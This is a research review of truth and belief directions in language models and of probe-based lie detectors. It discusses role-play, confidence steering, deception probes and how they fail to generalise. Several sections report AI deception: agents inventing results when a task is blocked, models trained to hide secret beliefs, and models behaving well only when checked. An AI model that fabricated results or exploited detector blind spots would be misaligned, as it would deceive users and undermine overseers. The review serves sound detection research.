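A direction could meet all four standards and represent the beliefs of a character the model is playing. To write well as Charles Darwin, who accepted natural selection and had never heard of DNA, a language model has to keep track of what Darwin would think. A direction that represented his beliefs would be accurate on most simple test statements, because Darwin and modern science agree about which numbers are larger and which country Paris is in. If they agreed on 90% of the statements, a probe for Darwin's beliefs would score 90%. The direction would be as coherent as Darwin was, and it could work in the same way for geology and for religion. The model would also use it, since pushing the statement "species change over time" towards "false" would make the Darwin it is playing deny evolution.

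Some evidence suggests that models represent other people's beliefs in this way. Zhu and colleagues (2024), as described by Schouten and colleagues, gave models short stories in which the main character may be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both what the character believes and what is true in the story, and steering along the directions improved the models' performance on questions about other minds. A direction can therefore pass both the accuracy and intervention tests when the belief it represents is a character's.

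Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes a model's truth-probe scores. They used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, if role-playing changes their scores differently, the difference should reflect the character's views.

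Describing the character in a prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as that character every time. The probe's scores for false statements fell, but they fell less for statements the character would have believed, and this held for all 15 characters. The role therefore had a small effect on the scores, but the model still represented the character's errors as much closer to false than to true.

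The table compares three kinds of training on the same model, which had effects of very different sizes. The probe's scale runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. In the behavioural tests, after the model had asserted a false statement, the researchers either challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked it a question whose answer depended on the statement.

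| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged (%) | Used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The longer training taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and had it reflect on itself in character. The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. That row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it uses different false statements and its probe figure covers only those that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them. But the rows show that the same kind of outward behaviour can go with very different internal changes. The model trained on 300 answers spoke as Darwin and mostly gave up Darwin's errors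 when challenged.

It often did so without dropping the role. The tendency models sometimes have to back down too readily is unlikely to explain this, because the model defended 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted. Something besides the character's beliefs therefore influenced what the character said, probably modern knowledge. Consistent with this, the model defended about 7% of false statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

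This evidence has two gaps. Sturgeon and colleagues did not steer the models, so they haven't shown that the probed state caused the retreats. They also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and one of their own figures supports this worry. After the short training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, of which training accounted for only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 in the original model, well above the average falsehood. Many textbooks once stated the false aether theory as fact, so a probe for familiar or plausible text would rate it highly too.

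A state that stays stable while the model plays Darwin could belong to the model or to the assistant persona. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a recent hypothesis by Marks and colleagues (2026) that a model always adopts whichever persona best fits the context. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a persona, which training has made the default. The probe might then be detecting the assistant's beliefs, which persist faintly when the assistant is asked to play Darwin. The large effect of training on bad medical advice is compatible with this reading, because that training may have changed the default persona. Separating the assistant's beliefs from the model's would require a task in which they lead to different behaviour, and it isn't clear that a model has any beliefs apart from those of the personas it adopts.

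### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The best evidence for a causally active state with a belief-like role comes from research on confidence. A person who doubts an answer may decide not to give it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave models factual questions with four answers to choose from and a fifth option, "5", for not answering.

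To find a direction for confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the researchers selected questions that the model had answered correctly. They compared the 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining with 25 on which the gap was small. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. They then steered the model along this direction on 500 other questions, changing its activations by no more than 6% of their typical length.

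| Steering | Abstained (%) | Correct when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5 | 59.2 |
| None | 28.2 | – |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0 | 53.7 |

The effect is large for such small pushes, and it changed with their strength. It is also the kind of effect a belief should have, because the model had to either answer or abstain, not just report its confidence. This is much stronger evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call "use" than the 0.05 shift in the truthfulness-spectrum study.

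However, the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain. The researchers ranked questions by the gap between the best answer and "5", the option to abstain, so the model was also more likely to abstain in the low-confidence group (an average probability of 0.27, compared with 0.12 in the other group). A direction that only made "5" more or less likely could produce the same change.

Kumaran and colleagues try to rule this out with a statistical analysis of how the steering worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than every real answer. A shift in probability from "5" to the real answers is therefore almost the same as the decision it is supposed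 to explain. The analysis can't distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the preference for "5".

The researchers also measured each model's confidence in its answers before offering the option to abstain, so this measure couldn't reflect a preference for "5". Confidence still predicted which questions the model later declined. For GPT-4o, confidence that was 0.1 higher went with a chance of abstaining about 12 percentage points lower, and question difficulty explained little beyond this. The relationship held in all four models tested. This evidence is correlational, but it makes it more plausible that the steering in Gemma acted on something like confidence.

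Even if it did, the state isn't a truth direction, because it concerns the model's own answer rather than the truth of a statement in the text. It also poorly predicted whether Gemma was right. A probe on the activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. A state can evidently strongly influence behaviour without being accurate, so an experimenter who looked for this one by training a probe on correct and incorrect answers might well have missed it.

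### Belief without an inner representation

Some philosophers would judge whether a model has beliefs from its behaviour, without looking inside it. On the view that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) call interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Decision theorists similarly infer people's degrees of belief from the bets they would accept. If interpretationism is right, a truth direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. A failed steering experiment could not show that a model lacks beliefs, and a successful one would only show how the model produces the behaviour that is our basis for attributing beliefs to it.

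Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many accounts, belief doesn't require an inner representation. They look for one in language models for practical reasons. Researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, but in 2024 its behaviour provided little evidence about belief. A model doesn't clearly have preferences, and offering it money for a correct forecast is pointless because it can't receive the payment.

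Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that behaviour can be quite informative. They gave nine models cases from three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and 13 asked for a decision.

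They then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief $z$, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision $j$, the probability of acting had to follow

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{act}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The condition on $\beta_j$ ensures that a stronger belief never makes the action less likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

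To test the assumption, they estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where 50% would be chance. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions also remained good for a kind of decision and an area that they had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

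Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. One instructed the model to act if the event was more than 33% likely, another made missing the event twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. All three imply acting above a probability of one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, whereas the strongest one stayed close to the threshold in every version. Its bets agreed with its stated probabilities even though it couldn't collect any winnings, which weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for distrusting behaviour.

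These results are good evidence for coherence and for a behavioural kind of use. They don't test accuracy, because a model with a consistently wrong estimate of a patient's risk would fit the formula just as well. They also don't show what the estimate corresponds to inside the network, or whether a direction represents it. All 16 questions address the same assistant, so a model that played a character consistently enough would pass. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

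They also looked at whether the beliefs belong to the model or to one run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning the model had written, so the same weights can produce quite different opinions about the same patient. This fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that truth directions respond to context, and it means that a probe reading taken after one line of reasoning may not show what the model would conclude after another.

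Smolin and Wilder suggest that researchers can use behavioural results to decide what to look for inside a model. Their 16 questions could also test a truth direction much more strictly than a single "TRUE" or "FALSE" does. Suppose steering raises a model's belief that a patient has kidney disease from 15% to 25%. The model should then report the higher probability and start recommending a test when told to use a threshold of 20%. It should still recommend one at 10% and decline at 33%. A direction that merely made the model more inclined to say yes might change the decision at 33% as well, and there would be no reason to expect it to raise the reported probability from 15% to 25%.

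## Does a lie detector need causal evidence?

Whether a lie detector needs causal evidence depends on its purpose. A monitor only has to flag dishonesty, so it can rely on a feature the model never uses, as long as that feature accompanies dishonesty wherever the monitor runs. A claim about how a model produces lies needs to be tested by intervention, because a feature can correlate with lying without the model using it. A tool for making models truthful has to improve their answers, and it may do so even if nobody knows what the direction it uses represents.

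Cooney, of the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it only detects something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it would support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

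### A probe on the wrong model

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a detector that cannot have had any causal role in the behavior it detects. The study took records of a Gemini model working as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools, and ran them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. It then trained probes on GLM's activations. Nothing in GLM can have caused what Gemini had already done, yet the probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. However, GLM's activations depend only on the record, so the probe can't detect anything that Gemini kept out of the record.

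A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work well as an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records containing falsified claims. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Suppose one record in a thousand is deceptive and, for simplicity, that the 2% false alarm rate applies to whole records. Among 10,000 records, the probe would catch about 6 of the 10 deceptive ones and raise about 200 false alarms.

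Thresholds also matter for the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They trained a linear probe on unfinished factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. According to Cooney, they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it, with the probe's direction unchanged.

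### When the correlation breaks

The main argument for causal evidence is that a feature with no role in producing lies may not always be present when the model lies. A model that doesn't need the feature to lie may lie without it in a new kind of conversation. It may also do so after further training, because training changes the model's weights to improve its outputs and does nothing to preserve features that don't affect those outputs.

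But steering wouldn't settle this worry, because the model may also be able to lie without using the steered direction, and a monitor on that direction would miss those lies. Evidence that the model can't deceive without the direction would be more useful for monitoring. Getting that evidence requires ablating the direction and testing the model on many kinds of lie, and further training could still give the model a new way to lie.

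Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that a feature for deception could be a by-product and still make a good detector. They think a detector can generalize only if some consistent internal mechanism is active whenever the model lies or deceives. They expect that simpler kinds of deception, such as trained reflexes, may not share such a mechanism.

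Cooney's experiments show how badly lie detectors can generalize. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy on models prompted to lie and on the 13 models trained to hide something. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5. The last detector in the table classifies the pattern of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after its answer.

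| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers in the trained models, but the threshold no longer fell between them.

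Cooney also prompted the original models to behave like some of the trained ones, which secretly assume that the user is a man or a woman. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even there, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its lower score on the trained models came from the training. Cooney had refitted every detector to each trained model, so an outdated direction can't explain the failures. These results show that correlations with lying do break down, but they don't show that a causally effective direction would have been more reliable, because Cooney didn't steer or ablate the directions.

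Broader training data can fix some of these failures without any causal test, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on narrow data were fragile, and more so in the larger models. After Kumar added training examples in varied styles, the average AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979 to 0.983 in both the 4B and 27B models. Narrow data is therefore a more likely cause of the fragility than model size, at least for changes of style.

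### Do causally effective directions detect better?

There seems to be no direct test of whether a lie detector needs causal evidence. Such a test would take directions with different measured effects on a model's honesty and compare how well they detect lies in settings they weren't trained on. Evidence from related questions is mixed.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives some support. The researchers looked for directions that predict whether a model will give in and switch its answer, and ablated one direction in each of three models. As detectors, the directions scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778, and even the weakest predicted switching significantly better than chance. Only ablating the best detector changed behaviour, reducing switching by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers decline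 to generalize from them.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found the opposite tendency when they studied a different property, people's birth years, in Llama-2-7B. They compared ordinary linear regression, regression with a penalty on large weights, and DAS, which picks a direction for its causal effect. They tested each direction by swapping the activations' component along it between prompts about two people and checking whether the predicted decade changed to match.

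| Method | Variation in birth year explained (%) | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 93 | 13.7 |
| Regression with penalty | 75 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 31 | 6.4 |

Without any intervention, the error is 13.7. DAS was slightly better than penalized regression at changing the answer but much worse at reading the birth year. The 93% is misleading, though, because Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the same 8,000 names they had fitted them to. A regression with 4,096 weights would explain about half of the variation even if the birth years were random.

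Their other experiment, on a small network that predicts sequences of symbols, avoids this problem. They fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance patterns in a sample couldn't affect the results. The probe fitted by ordinary regression again predicted its target most accurately, and intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. A feature the network doesn't use can therefore be a reliable indicator as long as the inputs stay the same. The worry about deception probes is that the inputs or the model will change.

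A developer also doesn't have to read and steer along one direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying the weights of the best classifier by the covariance matrix gives the direction of the difference in means. In the earlier example with two numbers, the classifier was (1, −0.8):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

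The result points the same way as the difference in means, (2, 0), so a developer can use the classifier to detect lies and the direction derived from it to steer the model. If pushing along the classifier's own direction has little effect, that is no reason to distrust the classifier as a detector.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the closest evidence on deception itself. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given a scenario containing a fact and then answered a user's question about it. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the other set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive. Luikham trained probes and derived steering directions from each set, then tested them on the other. A second language model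 rated how deceptive each steered answer was, from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Probe's balanced accuracy | Fabrication, pushed towards deception | Fabrication, pushed towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 6.2 → 84.8 | 6.2 → 1.3 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.0 → 22.4 | 92.8 → 37.8 |

The probe from spontaneous deception transferred better, but the steering direction from instructed deception pushed the model more strongly towards fabrication. This counts somewhat against the idea that causal directions are better at detecting deception, but the probes and the steering directions weren't the same vectors. The best probes mostly came from the answer tokens at layer 35, while the best steering directions came from the last prompt token at layers 19 to 32. A probe at that prompt token could hardly detect spontaneous deception (0.530).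 However, the instructed-deception probe in the table also came from that token, and it transferred better than the instructed-deception probes from the answer tokens.

The instructed direction didn't always have the larger steering effect either. For omissions on spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous direction raised a baseline of 49.7 to 87.8 or lowered it to 14.0, compared with 75.5 and 17.4 for the instructed direction. Luikham also found that steering made 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications honest with the instructed direction, 86.2% with the spontaneous one, and 35% on average with random directions. The first two figures match 28 and 25 answers out of 29, so they may differ by only three answers. The gap between these figures and the average for random directions is much more convincing.

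### Before an agent's deceptive act

An agent that can't finish a task may say so, or it may invent a result. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations predict which it will do. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and marked the first step at which the agent either admitted the problem or began to deceive. Their detector compared a run's average activations before that step with those of 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs.

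On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, the AUROC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven of them. With only the first step of a run, it was 0.512, and with the first ten it was 0.800. A monitor could therefore give a warning before anything suspicious appears in the text. The labels record what the agent did, so the warning doesn't necessarily reflect an intention to deceive.

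Li, Guo and colleagues then steered the runs that the detector flagged toward honesty, using the difference in means between honest and deceptive runs. The share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. Of the 250 deceptive runs, the detector had flagged 216, and 121 of these became honest. It had also flagged 48 honest runs, and 13 of these became deceptive. The main results don't include a comparison with steering along a random direction, so it is unclear how many of the 121 runs changed because of the chosen direction and how many changed because steering disturbed the model.

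Steering would reduce deception overall only where deception is common. It corrected 48.4% of all deceptive runs but made 5.2% of all honest runs deceptive. If those rates held where 1% of runs are deceptive, steering 1,000 runs would correct about 5 of the 10 deceptive ones and make about 50 honest ones deceptive. The two effects balance when roughly one run in ten is deceptive.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

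All of these scores depend on labels. An answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell whether it does. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers also need to know whether the model is trying to create a false belief. A poker player who bluffs is trying to do so, but an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A model trained to give false answers after a certain trigger may be more like the opossum, responding to the trigger without trying to make anyone believe something false.

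Role-play makes it even harder to label a statement as a lie. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it surrounded the denial with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, a model from another company, it returned to its own identity as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. When they told it that it *was* Qwen, they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim, which may therefore have been a sincere mistake.

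Wrong labels distort accuracy and intervention scores in the same way. Suppose a test set contains 100 false answers labelled as lies, but the prompt had led the model to believe 30 of them. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would flag only the other 70 and be scored as missing 30 lies, while a probe that only recognized false statements would flag all 100. Similarly, steering the model to say what it believes would correct 70 answers, while steering it towards accepted facts, whatever it believes, would correct all 100. Both tests would therefore give a higher score to a direction that tracks factual truth than to one that tracks lying.

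Researchers can avoid the problem by changing what they try to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition counts a flat-earther character's claims as lies, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect users from falsehoods. Under the weak hope, researchers may need only to label behaviour, such as inventing a file. But Smith and colleagues worry most about models that behave well whenever anyone checks, and behavioural labels are least helpful for those models.

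Cooney tried to verify that the models held the beliefs. One model, trained to assume secretly that the user is a woman, denies knowing the user's gender but uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. On new tasks of this kind, the models with a secret about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. This behavior is better evidence of belief than the training alone. But the method is circular, as Cooney acknowledges, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that researchers can expose in some other way.

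Smith and colleagues suggest testing lie detectors in games, which requires no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players should each win half the time, so if one gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful. In Werewolf, however, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, and a probe that only recognized a player's role would help just as much. They therefore recommend checking whether the detector still helps in variations of the game and in related games.
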